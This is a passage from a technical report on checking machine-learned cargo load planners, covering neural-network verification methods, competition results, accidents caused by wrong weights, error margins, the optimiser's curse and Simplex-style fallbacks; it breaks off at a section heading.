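The designer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and highest value through the formula. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails. The two differences cannot both be positive, so no input produces 2, but the method bounds each difference separately and does not account for this.

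Splitting the region restores it. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU is zero and the first equals x₁ − x₂, so their sum is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first ReLU is zero and the second equals x₂ − x₁, so the sum is again at most 1. These two cases cover every input, and the sum reaches 1 when one tank is full and the other is empty. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the limit of 1.5 holds.

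Branch and bound automates this. The verifier picks a neuron whose input could have either sign, splits the problem by that sign, and bounds each part again. It discards a part once the bound meets the limit, and stops if it finds an input that breaks the limit. *E-Globe* (2026) notes that splitting every such neuron creates exponentially many parts. Thirty neurons give about a billion, so the method depends on bounds tight enough to discard large groups of parts early.

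Straight lines give tighter bounds than intervals. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. If d = x₁ − x₂, the imbalance is at most (d + 1)/2 + (−d + 1)/2. The d terms cancel and leave 1, which proves the limit without splitting. But these bounds are often loose too. ReLU(d) − ReLU(2d) is never positive, yet the best bound from such lines is 0.5, and reaching 0 requires splitting on the sign of d. The strongest verifiers therefore combine linear bounds with splitting.

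A third approach encodes the network as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, the output y satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,b, \quad y \le z - l(1-b), \quad b \in \{0,1\}$$

If b = 1, these conditions force y = z, and if b = 0, they force y = 0. A solver like the ones that produce load plans then searches for the input with the largest output. If it finishes, it returns the exact worst case and the input that causes it. This method needs one 0-1 variable for each neuron that could switch, so large networks are slow to solve.

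### Worst cases in power-grid networks

The closest applied results come from electricity grids. Operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem, which sets each generator's output to meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping lines, voltages and generators within limits. Neural networks can approximate the solutions much faster than a solver can compute them, but their answers may break those limits.

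Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, were the first to compute worst cases for such networks. They used a simplified linear model of the grid and let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Their networks had three hidden layers of 50 neurons. On average, a laptop took 3.4 minutes to tighten the bounds on the neurons and 1.4 minutes to solve the mixed-integer programs. For three of the seven grids, the table compares the worst violation among 100,000 sampled loads with the worst the solver found. A bus is a junction in the grid.

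| Grid | Generator limits, samples | Generator limits, solver | Line limits, samples | Line limits, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 0 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 300 buses | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload was nearly 33 times larger than any in the samples. On the 57-bus grid, the solver found that no load in the region overloads a line.

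These guarantees have a weakness that an assessor should look for in similar work. To keep the programs small, Venzke and colleagues fixed the 56.5% of neurons that were always on or always off across the samples. A fixed neuron might still switch at an input outside the samples, so a strict proof may fix a neuron only if its bounds show that it cannot switch.

The worst inputs lay at the edges of the region. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range of loads to 68–92% without changing the networks, the worst cases on three grids fell to less than a fifth of their previous values. For a load planner, this suggests training on a wider range of weights than the planner will accept in service.

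Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, moved to the full non-linear equations and to grids of up to 793 buses. Their networks have three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons. They used the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines line bounds with branch and bound, to narrow down the largest possible violation by repeatedly testing whether it could exceed a given size. They allowed 100 seconds for the smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones. They also trained a second version of each network with a penalty on its worst-case bound. The table covers the networks that predict voltages and gives violations as multiples of a reference value.

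| Grid | Neurons per layer | Generator power bound, ordinary training | Same, with penalty | Voltage bound, ordinary training | Same, with penalty | Worst voltage violation in 5,000 tests, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 100 | 68.89 | 0.73 | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 buses | 100 | 70.98 | 2.32 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 300 buses | 150 | 171.85 | 17.20 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
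| 793 buses | 250 | 3,820 | 4.66 | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The penalty shrank the bounds greatly and lengthened training by at most 42%. On the 57-bus grid, it brought the bound on line violations to zero, which proves that the line limits hold. Most of the other bounds remain above zero. When Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all operational constraints, they mean they obtained a bound for each one. For the largest grid, the true worst voltage violation lies between 0.05 and 0.35. The wide gap comes partly from the time limit and partly from loose bounds on the non-linear equations.

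Giraud and colleagues argue that the remaining generator violations matter less, because a program can clamp a generator's setting to its limit. Voltages and line flows depend on all the settings together, so a program cannot clamp them directly. On a ship, the number of containers in a bay is like a generator setting, while GM and the bending moment are like voltages.

They also tested networks that predict only the generator settings and use a conventional iterative solver to compute the rest of the grid's state. The verifier could not propagate its bounds through that solver. DNV's lashing calculation would pose the same problem because it also repeats until the forces settle.

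### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools took part. The main track had 3,373 questions, each with a time limit. α,β-CROWN won by settling 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

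| Question set | Parameters per network | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Optimal power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Small image classifiers with attention layers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

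The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The questions about the huge image classifier allow only slight changes to a picture, in some cases to a single pixel. The power-flow questions also concern changes around one known load profile, and they tolerate some violation. The 68 of 69 result therefore does not mean that verifiers have solved the whole-range problem that Giraud and colleagues studied.

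Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. An early prototype did so 955 times, and the winner once. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed counterexample only if they can confirm it, so a false proof that no other tool refutes can go unnoticed. This risk is especially high for the attention-layer questions, because their designers had removed most cases with counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these questions, but it also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so the winner's 123 is the safer figure. The organisers eventually want to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds, as proof logs already provide for solvers.

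Even a correct proof may not apply to the program in service. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Engineers may also compress a network before installing it. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the EU's aviation regulator and the software company Daedalean, treats as fundamental the requirement that guarantees still hold after the network is moved from the development computer to the operational one. An assessor should therefore ask for a proof about the installed version that allows for rounding.

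### Why load planners are harder

Many load planners use attention layers, which weigh each item of cargo against the others. The layer gives each item a score, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying these layers to softmax and to the products of varying quantities inside the layer. Unlike a ReLU, which has two straight pieces, these functions curve everywhere.

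Suppose a layer takes a softmax-weighted average of the masses of two containers, 5 and 3 tonnes, and each score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each softmax weight lies between 0.269 and 0.731. Bounding the two weights separately gives an average of up to 0.731 × 5 + 0.731 × 3 = 5.85 tonnes, which is more than the mass of either container. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that the worst case always occurs with every score at its minimum or maximum, and that a verifier needs to try only about as many combinations as there are items. In this example, the largest possible average is 0.731 × 5 + 0.269 × 3 = 4.46 tonnes. They also prove that the score ranges alone cannot yield a tighter bound, so any improvement has to use information about how the scores vary together.

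Loading is also a long sequence of decisions. On the four-port voyages of van Twiller and colleagues, the planner makes 72 decisions, one for each of 12 cargo classes on each of six port pairs, and each decision changes the input to the next. To prove something about the finished load, a verifier would have to chain 72 copies of the network, and any looseness in the early bounds would carry through to the end. The alternative is to define a set of safe partial loads and prove that no single decision leads out of it. The competition's questions about controllers take this approach, but their systems have at most six state variables, while the full record of a voyage on this 20-location ship has 1,440 amounts.

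A proof usually covers only one number of items. A network that accepts any number of items in effect computes a different formula for each number, so a proof for 40 pallets does not cover 39.

When a planner makes whole-number choices, a small change in input can make its output jump. If it puts each pallet in the highest-scoring position, one extra kilogram can change the first choice and every later one. A verifier can handle a single choice by proving that some permitted position always outscores the forbidden ones, but the number of cases multiplies with each further choice. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) is an example of early work on on/off decisions in electricity.

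Finally, the feasible set changes with the cargo and may be empty. The region described earlier for the small aircraft includes five pallets of 6,000 kg, which would bring its mass to 90,000 kg, above the maximum of 82,000 kg. No planner could load them all, so the claim "every output is feasible" is false whatever the network does. Restricting the region to at most 22,000 kg of cargo removes these cases. With many interacting limits, describing exactly which loads have a feasible plan can be as hard as load planning itself. Bounds can help find some of the impossible cases. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) applies them directly to a power-flow problem to flag cases in which every option breaks a constraint or costs more than it is worth.

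### Smaller claims within reach

No published result comes close to proving that a realistic ship planner always produces a feasible plan. Proofs about parts of a planner are more practical.

One such part is a single decision. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers and chooses among five manoeuvres. A network that takes the weights of five pallets and chooses one of five positions for the heaviest could have the same shape. The three best tools settled every ACAS Xu question within a limit of about two minutes, so it is realistic to prove that such a network never puts the heaviest pallet in the tail.

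The competition's new question format can also compare two runs of the same network. A designer could ask whether making a container heavier, with everything else unchanged, ever moves it to a higher tier. Trained networks often lack such commonsense properties. The competition included 50 questions of this type about ACAS Xu networks, and the tools found a counterexample for each.

Repair steps are another candidate for proof. For a program that swaps pallets, a person can prove from the code that it either returns a plan that passed every test or reports failure. If each swap must reduce the total excess, the program cannot run forever, because there are finitely many plans. Gradual projection suits a network verifier because the operation that keeps only positive excesses is a ReLU. With fixed coefficients, each step for the 1,000-TEU ship amounts to a layer of 25 ReLUs for the limits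 and 20 that keep the amounts from going negative. A verifier could try to bound the violation left after a fixed number of steps, although 150 steps would add 6,750 ReLUs. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes a broader family of networks that end in repair or completion layers, and methods for guaranteeing the quality of their answers.

A short heuristic that people can read may not need a verifier. FunSearch, DeepMind's system for program search with a language model, produced one for online bin packing. The heuristic uses a priority function to score each bin that has room for the next item, then puts the item in the bin with the highest score. The standard rule, Best Fit, chooses the fullest bin with room. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants* (2025) reports that FunSearch's heuristic and one from the paper's own search both used bins more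 efficiently than Best Fit on test sets of 120 to 1,000 items.

If the bins are container stacks with a maximum weight, two properties have proofs of a few lines each. The first is that no stack ever exceeds its maximum. Every stack starts empty, and a container goes only where its weight still fits, so each placement keeps all stacks within their limits. This holds for any number of containers and any priority function.

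The second proof concerns waste and requires the program to start a new stack only when a container fits on no existing one. For any two stacks, the first container of the later stack did not fit on the earlier one, so together the two stacks weigh more than one stack's maximum. At most one stack can therefore be half full or less, so the program never uses more than twice the smallest possible number of equal stacks. A program search may favour code that starts new stacks early, so the designer should put the rule in the surrounding loop, where the search cannot change it.

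Neither proof depends on the mix of weights, but measured performance does. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) cites evidence that these heuristics fail to generalise when the problem's parameters change. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) benchmarks five of them on a wide range of problem sets for the same reason. The proofs also don't cover GM or the centre of gravity, which depend on all the stacks together.

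### Is proof needed if every plan is checked?

If a sound checker tests every plan, no plan that breaks a limit it checks will reach the loaders, however badly the network behaves. A proof about the network therefore adds little to safety for those limits. It also doesn't protect against a missing limit or a wrong weight.

Using a checker does not establish in advance how many plans will be rejected. Suppose an airline proves that its planner always meets the centre-of-gravity limit for a certain range of loads, and 97% of its departures fall within that range. The checker can then reject at most 3% of plans for breaking that limit, so the airline knows how much fallback capacity it needs for those rejections. The 97% is still a statistical estimate of future traffic.

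A feasibility check also does not limit how wasteful an accepted plan can be. Venzke and colleagues computed the largest gap between the cost of their networks' answers and the lowest possible cost. On the 118-bus grid, this gap was 1.6% of the cost at full load, compared with 0.2% in the worst sample. Solving the programs for that grid took 25.6 minutes on average, and those for the two largest grids were still unsolved after three hours.

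*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) argues against using verification to decide which networks to adopt, because it takes a lot of computation and is too pessimistic when worst cases are often orders of magnitude worse than the average. It favours networks that certify their own answers. A load planner could do something similar by solving a version of the problem that allows fractional placements, which gives an upper bound on how good any plan for that day's cargo could be. Comparing the actual plan with that bound would reveal a wasteful plan without any proof about the network. However, this check can only be done once the plan exists, which may be half an hour before departure.

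Proving properties of the network is therefore optional for a planner with an independent checker and a dependable fallback. It is most worthwhile where a late rejection would cause serious problems, and then for a narrow claim about the limit that causes most rejections. A failed attempt can also be useful, because engineers can add the counterexample load to their tests. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) searches directly for inputs where a network predicts that a grid meets a limit but the physical equations give a violation of at least a chosen size. The same search would suit a planner that relies on a trained estimate of lashing forces.

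## Catching wrong weights and misplaced cargo

Suppose the rearmost pallet in the aft plan weighs 5,610 kg, although its label says 5,500 kg. The planner reads the label and puts the small aircraft's centre of gravity at take-off at 20.4 m, exactly on the rear limit. The plan checker reads the same label and also gets 20.4 m. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but the real centre of gravity is outside the limit:

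$$\frac{1{,}632{,}000 + 110 \times 28}{80{,}000 + 110} = 20.41 \text{ m}$$

Separate code and separate authors do not help here, because both programs rely on the same label. An error in shared data is a common-cause failure, and the only way to find it is to compare the data with something else, ideally the physical load.

### Golden Ray

The car carrier Golden Ray left Brunswick, Georgia, at about 01:00 on 8 September 2019 with 4,161 vehicles. According to NTSB's *Capsizing of Roll-on/Roll-off Vehicle Carrier Golden Ray* (2021), it leaned 4° and 6° in two left turns and came back upright each time. Then, in a 68° right turn at about 13 knots, it heeled 60° to port in less than a minute. Water poured in through an open side door. Four engineers were trapped below for nearly 40 hours before rescuers cut through the hull. Everyone survived, but the ship and its cargo, together worth about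 $205 million, were a total loss.

Before departure, the chief officer used the ship's stability program, which gave a GM of 2.45 m and, by the officer's account, an "ok". The U.S. Coast Guard's *GOLDEN RAY Intact Stability* (2020) used the recorded tank levels and the final cargo plan to calculate the real GM as 1.76 m. That is far above the general minimum of 0.15 m, but the ship's stability booklet called for at least 2.54 m at that draught and trim. The ship also failed some of the tests for larger heel angles. Between 30° and 40°, the area under its GZ curve was 0.005 m·rad, a sixth of the required 0.03.

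The program itself was probably sound. When the charterer entered the recorded data into the same program on a sister ship, it gave a GM of 1.8 m and marked three stability requirements "Not OK". Approval tests for stability software check its calculations, so they don't protect against a wrong entry.

Salt water ruined the computer, so nobody knows exactly what the chief officer entered. The NTSB traced the error to the ballast figures by elimination. Fuel and fresh water had hardly changed, and the cargo figures were probably right. The chief officer's estimates of 1.3 and 2 tonnes per vehicle give a net cargo gain in Brunswick within a tonne of the 373 tonnes in the final plan. The crew had pumped out about 1,500 tonnes of ballast before an earlier port, Jacksonville, to reduce the ship's draught, and the chief officer may have failed to account for this. With another 1,492 tonnes of ballast,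 the ship would have met the international stability code. But its GM would have been only 2.25 m, so this omission alone does not explain the reported 2.45 m.

The crew could have caught the error with equipment already on board. The ship's tank-monitoring system could send ballast levels straight to the stability program, but the chief officer typed them in by hand. The crew had compared the sensors with manual soundings and found them close, but nobody then checked the typed figures against the sensor readings.

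The most direct check was a function that measures GM. It pumps ballast from one side of the ship to the other until the ship heels by up to 1°. If a weight $w$ moves a distance $d$ across a ship of displacement Δ and produces a small heel θ, then

$$GM = \frac{w\,d}{\Delta \tan\theta}$$

At Golden Ray's displacement of 35,044 tonnes, heeling the ship 1° takes about 1,500 tonne-metres if its metacentric height (GM) is 2.45 m, but only 1,080 if it is 1.76 m. If the tanks were 25 m apart (an invented figure), the pump would have to move 60 tonnes in the first case and 43 in the second. The test result does not depend on records of where the ballast or cargo is. The crew did not run this test before departure.

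Comparing the reported GM of 2.45 m with two other figures on paper would also have raised an alarm. It was below the booklet's minimum of 2.54 m, and it was 0.49 m higher than the GM the chief officer had reported on leaving Jacksonville, although the total ballast had not changed in Brunswick. The Coast Guard calculated that GM had fallen by 0.15 m between the two departures.

The chief officer told investigators that nobody else on board could use the program, and neither the master nor the company checked the result. Since January 2020, the SOLAS treaty has required the master of a cargo ship to determine its stability after loading and before departure. The master can do this by calculation, so a master who reuses the same ballast figures could still miss an error like this.

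### The TUI loadsheet

On 21 July 2020, a TUI Boeing 737 took off from Birmingham for Palma de Mallorca weighing 1,244 kg more than its loadsheet showed. AAIB (2021), the UK's air accident investigators, traced the error to the airline's recently upgraded reservation system. The programmers worked in a country where "Miss" meant a girl and "Ms" a woman, so the system gave 38 women with the title "Miss" a child's standard weight of 35 kg instead of a woman's 69 kg.

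Staff had known about the fault for 11 days. On 10 July, a dispatcher noticed a woman listed as a child, and a search of the same flight found two more. Teams began changing the titles by hand before each day's flights, and from 17 July a program did it automatically. The program could not change the bookings of passengers who had already checked in, and online check-in opened 24 hours before departure. The teams did not work over the weekend before the flight. On the Monday, a programmer was modifying the program, which may have stopped it working.

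The pilots noticed that their flight plan predicted a take-off weight of 66,495 kg with 29 children on board, while the loadsheet gave 64,889 kg and 65 children. The commander thought 65 was high but plausible, because passengers had often changed their trips at short notice before the Covid shutdown. After a brief discussion, the pilots accepted the loadsheet.

The take-off was safe by a small margin. The pilots had allowed for a 5-knot tailwind, but the air was calm. Their thrust setting of 88.3% was above the 88.2% that the real weight required in those conditions.

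A fixed limit on the difference between the two documents would have caught the error. The airline already required a new loadsheet for last-minute changes of more than 500 kg, and the documents differed by 1,606 kg. But the same system would have produced the new loadsheet, again counting the women as children. To resolve the discrepancy, staff needed information from another source, such as a count of the children at the gate.

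### Weighing each item

Weighing cargo is the earliest way to catch a wrong weight. An amendment to SOLAS made this a legal duty for sea containers in July 2016. The shipper must declare a verified gross mass for every packed container, and a ship may not load a container without one. The shipper can either weigh the packed container on certified equipment or weigh the contents and packing materials separately, by a nationally approved method, and add the container's empty weight. The rule does not cover ballast or cars driven on board, so it would not have helped Golden Ray.

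The best-known evidence on misdeclared weights predates the rule. After the hull of the container ship MSC Napoli failed in the English Channel in 2007, the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch compared the declared and actual weights of about 660 containers from its deck. The declared weight was wrong by more than 3 tonnes for 137 of them, about one in five, and the largest error was 20 tonnes. Together, these containers were 312 tonnes heavier than declared. Because each error exceeded 3 tonnes but the average excess was only 2.3 tonnes, some containers must have been lighter than declared. Such errors partly cancel out in the ship's total weight, but a single 20-tonne error can overload a stack.

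These figures show the problem the rule was meant to solve, not how common misdeclaration is now. Verified weights can also be inexact. Several governments act only on differences above about 5%, which is a tonne on a 20-tonne container. A terminal that reweighs containers, for example with crane sensors, can compare each result with the declared weight. The crane's scale is the likely cause if nearly every container differs by the same percentage, but a single container that stands out probably has a wrong declaration.

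Airports are trying newer methods, and *LHR AI-powered cargo trial evaluates measurement strategies* (Henry-Fellows, 2026) reports on a trial at London Heathrow. A camera can measure a pallet's size, but it cannot show whether a box holds heavy machine parts or light clothes. An assessor should therefore ask for the errors in any such trial, in kilograms against a certified scale, including the largest ones.

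Errors can also enter between the scale and the planner. NBAA, the US business aviation association, describes a system from the software company Abomis that takes baggage and cargo weights directly from airport scales. This removes the retyping that probably went wrong on Golden Ray. But if the planner and the checker both rely on that feed, a faulty scale will give both the same wrong weight.

### Flagging implausible records

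Some errors are visible in the records alone. While reconstructing Golden Ray's load, the U.S. Coast Guard found an entry for 14 pickup trucks with a total weight of 154 tonnes, or 11 tonnes each. The real total was about 34 tonnes. A program that stores a normal weight range for each type of cargo would reject this entry. The investigators also added up manufacturers' weights for every vehicle on board and got a total 2.2% higher than the cargo plan's, a difference they considered small.

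A useful set of tests covers single records, totals and changes over time. A container should weigh at least as much as an empty one and no more than its rated maximum. The number of children should be close to the number booked. GM should not rise by half a metre in a port where the crew took on no ballast.

Operators should set these thresholds in advance, because under time pressure people can find an innocent explanation for almost any number, as the TUI crew did. A trained model can help by ranking records by how unusual they are compared with past loads. But if the training data contained the fault, the model will treat it as normal.

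### Confirming positions

Correctly weighed cargo in the wrong place can do more damage than a small weight error. In the central plan for the small aircraft, the pallet at 16 m weighs 5,500 kg and the one at 28 m weighs 3,000 kg. If the loaders swap them after the checker has approved the plan, the centre of gravity at take-off is at 20.25 m instead of 19.875 m, still within the limits. After the aircraft has burned 10,000 kg of fuel, the centre of gravity reaches 20.43 m, behind the rear limit.

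Passengers can be out of place too. Before a charter flight from Malta to Manchester in 2017, nobody told the handling agent where the passengers were sitting. The agent assumed they were spread evenly, but more of them were towards the front. According to the AAIB, the pilot had to pull back much harder than usual to lift the nose.

The usual remedy for misplaced cargo is to scan each unit's label and position marking as the loaders lock the unit in place. The checker should then run again on the scanned positions, because the loaders may have had a good reason to depart from the plan. Scanning does not detect a label on the wrong pallet, which is one reason to measure the loaded carrier as well.

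### Measuring the loaded carrier

A ship's draught shows its total weight. Each extra centimetre of draught on Golden Ray corresponded to 56.1 tonnes, so 1,492 tonnes of ballast would have changed it by about 27 cm. If the stability program had included that ballast, it would have predicted a mean draught of about 9.62 m in Brunswick's slightly salty water. The crew read 9.43 m, and the 19 cm gap should have prompted questions even though draught readings are imprecise. The crew's reading was 8 cm deeper than the draught in the Coast Guard's model, a difference of about 450 tonnes. The error in the pickup trucks' weight would have changed the draught by only 2 cm, too little to notice.

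Draught does not show how high the weight is. Putting 500 tonnes of cargo on deck 12 instead of deck 2 leaves the draught the same but makes GM much smaller, so a ship also needs a heeling test like the one available on Golden Ray. Weight on the wrong side shows up as a list. The Coast Guard's model, with the cargo placed as planned, leaned 4.6° to starboard, but the real ship had left the berth almost upright. The investigators concluded that some vehicles were probably to port or starboard of their planned positions.

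On an aircraft, sensors in the landing gear can measure both weight and balance. Suppose the small aircraft has its nose wheel 5 m behind the reference point and its main wheels 20.8 m behind it. The table shows how different errors in the central plan would change the measurements.

| Error | Total mass | Centre of gravity | Load on nose wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 kg | 19.875 m | 4,684 kg |
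| Pallet at 28 m is 110 kg too heavy | +110 kg | +1.1 cm | −50 kg |
| Every pallet is 2% too heavy | +400 kg | −0.2 cm | +33 kg |
| Pallets at 16 m and 28 m are swapped | no change | +37.5 cm | −1,899 kg |

If the sensors can be off by 200 kg at the nose wheel and 800 kg in total, they will reveal the swap but neither weight error. Onboard weighing can therefore supplement ground scales but not replace them.

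FAA's *Aircraft Weight and Balance Control* (2019), guidance from the US aviation regulator, lets an operator use a certified onboard system as its main source of weight and balance data. The operator must show that the system keeps its certified accuracy, calibrate it periodically and still complete a load manifest. The operator should also allow for the system's error. On the small aircraft, an error of 200 kg at the nose wheel shifts the measured centre of gravity by 4 cm. Avix Aero, a Texas company, is developing a system that it says uses the landing-gear struts as scales and processes the readings with AI. In NBAA's article, the company does not give the system's error in kilograms, which an assessor would need.

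An operator that relies on onboard weighing alone again has only one source of data. It should compare the measurement with the weights and positions in the plan and investigate any difference that the two methods' known errors can't explain. The fallback procedure covers what to do with the plan in the meantime.

### A margin for the remaining errors

Small errors will get through all these checks, so the plan needs a margin to absorb them. Suppose each pallet's weight has an independent error with a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of 2% of that weight. The effect on balance depends on how far the pallet is from the centre of gravity. For a loaded mass $W$, the standard deviation of the centre of gravity is approximately

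$$\sigma_{CG} = \frac{1}{W}\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(x_i - x_{CG})^2}$$

| Position | Weight | Standard deviation of weight | Distance from 20.4 m | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 2,500 kg | 50 kg | −8.4 m | −420 kg·m |
| 16 m | 3,000 kg | 60 kg | −4.4 m | −264 kg·m |
| 20 m | 4,000 kg | 80 kg | −0.4 m | −32 kg·m |
| 24 m | 5,000 kg | 100 kg | 3.6 m | 360 kg·m |
| 28 m | 5,500 kg | 110 kg | 7.6 m | 836 kg·m |

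For the aft plan, the square root of the sum of the squared products is 1,037 kg·m. Dividing by 80,000 kg gives 0.013 m. The plan's calculated centre of gravity is exactly on the limit and errors are equally likely in either direction, so the real centre of gravity is outside the limit about half the time.

A margin of three standard deviations is about 0.04 m, so the checker should require a calculated value of at most 20.36 m. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plan calculated at 20.36 m exceeds the real limit on about one flight in 740. Swapping the last two pallets of the aft plan gives 20.375 m, which is still above 20.36 m. Swapping the first two as well gives 20.35 m, which passes the take-off test, but the plan still fails after the fuel burn.

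The table also shows that the rearmost pallet accounts for 65% of the variance, so better data would help most there. If the operator weighed that pallet precisely, the standard deviation would fall from 0.013 to 0.008 m.

The FAA has operators protect the manufacturer's limits in a similar way, by "curtailing" the permitted range of weight and balance. The operator works out how far each normal variation could move the centre of gravity, combines the results and narrows the range accordingly. Some of the FAA's examples of these variations are also covered by the margins that Airbus subtracts on the A320, and another is passengers choosing their own seats. For service carts, the operator must assume that the largest number of carts moves the greatest distance, unless its procedures restrict them.

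That is closer to a worst case than to a standard deviation. If 2% were the largest possible error on each pallet, the worst combination would move the aft plan's centre of gravity by 0.024 m. The 0.04 m margin is larger because it also allows for individual errors above 2%. Operators therefore need to know whether their figure is a maximum error or a standard deviation. The FAA lets them allow for minor errors in bag counts if survey data support the amount, and a cargo operator could survey its pallet weights in the same way. The FAA's list of common curtailments does not include freight heavier than its label.

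Some software now calculates the curtailment for each load instead of using a fixed worst case. NBAA reports that Aircraft Performance Group offers such software and promotes it as allowing more freedom in loading. This method also lets plans come closer to the manufacturer's limits, so accurate data matter more.

Margins of this kind do not cover errors that share a single cause. If each of 38 passengers' weights were wrong by 34 kg, independently and in either direction, the errors would typically add up to about 210 kg. On the TUI flight, the errors were all in the same direction and totalled 1,244 kg. The margin also does not cover a swap of two pallets, which moved the central plan's centre of gravity by about 30 times the standard deviation that weight errors produce.

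### The optimiser's curse

The margin calculation assumes that the errors have nothing to do with which plan the planner chose. That assumption fails when the planner chooses using the same uncertain numbers. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when people choose the option with the best estimate, it tends to be worse than estimated, even if no estimate is biased. This is because an option is more likely to rank first if its error makes it look better than it is. In their example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by that amount on average.

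The same thing can happen with cargo. Suppose an airline has a large stock of pallets that all weigh 5,000 kg and earn the same revenue. The errors in their labelled weights have a standard deviation of 100 kg. For each of five positions, the planner compares three pallets and picks the one with the lowest labelled weight, because it appears to leave the most room for other cargo. On average, the chosen label is 85 kg too low, so the aircraft carries 425 kg more than the weight on its loadsheet. If the planner compares 20 pallets for each position, the average error grows to 187 kg per pallet, or 935 kg in total. A faster planner can therefore make the problem worse by considering more options.

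Real pallets differ in weight, which weakens the effect. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulation results but confirmed that expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. When the true values differ widely, errors rarely change which option ranks first.

The direction of the error depends on the planner's objective. A planner rewarded for a rearward centre of gravity tends to put pallets with overstated weights at the back. The real centre of gravity is then slightly further forward than calculated, which burns more fuel but is safe for the rear limit. A planner rewarded for carrying more cargo tends to select cargo with understated weights, which is dangerous. A learned planner could learn this bias in training if some shippers regularly understate weights, because their cargo would appear to earn more per kilogram.

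Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what is already known about similar options. Suppose real pallet weights average 5,000 kg with a standard deviation of 100 kg, and label errors have the same standard deviation. The best estimate is then halfway between the label and the average, so the planner should treat a label of 4,850 kg as 4,925 kg.

A simpler remedy is to weigh the selected pallets again. Errors in the new measurements did not affect the selection, so the new weights are as likely to be too high as too low. This works only if the new weights go to the checker and not back to the planner for another round of selection.

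## Falling back when a plan is rejected

When the checker rejects a plan, the loaders still need instructions for the cargo waiting on the quay or the ramp. The fallback either supplies another plan or stops loading. Operators have to design, time and practise it before the learned planner goes into service, because a rejection close to departure leaves no time to invent one.

### The Simplex architecture

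The usual model for a fallback is the Simplex architecture from control engineering. A complex component that nobody can fully verify runs the system while a simple monitor watches it. If the monitor detects trouble, a simple trusted component takes over. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the term to a 1998 paper and its use in aerospace to Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses the architecture as the run-time layer for systems that contain trained components.

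*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains this kind of fallback with the example of sorting a list. The fast sorting program is too complex to verify, but a slower one, bubble sort, has been proved correct. A verified guard lets the fast program rearrange the items but not alter, add or delete any, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or overruns a timer, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the final result is correct whatever the fast program does.

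Load planning fits this pattern closely. The guard's two duties correspond to the checker's tests that the plan includes every item exactly once and meets the limits. But bubble sort always works as a fallback because every list can be sorted. Some cargo has no feasible plan, so no solver can always serve as the fallback for load planning, and the last resort has to be leaving cargo behind or stopping.

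Sha treats moving machines differently because a flight computer often cannot check whether a command is correct, only whether the aircraft could still be recovered afterwards. On the Boeing 777, the sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that a simpler controller, based on the 747's, can handle. The checker can test all of a finished load plan before anyone acts, as with the sorted list. Carrying out the plan is more like flying, because each lift changes the state from which a fallback would have to start.

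### Run-time assurance

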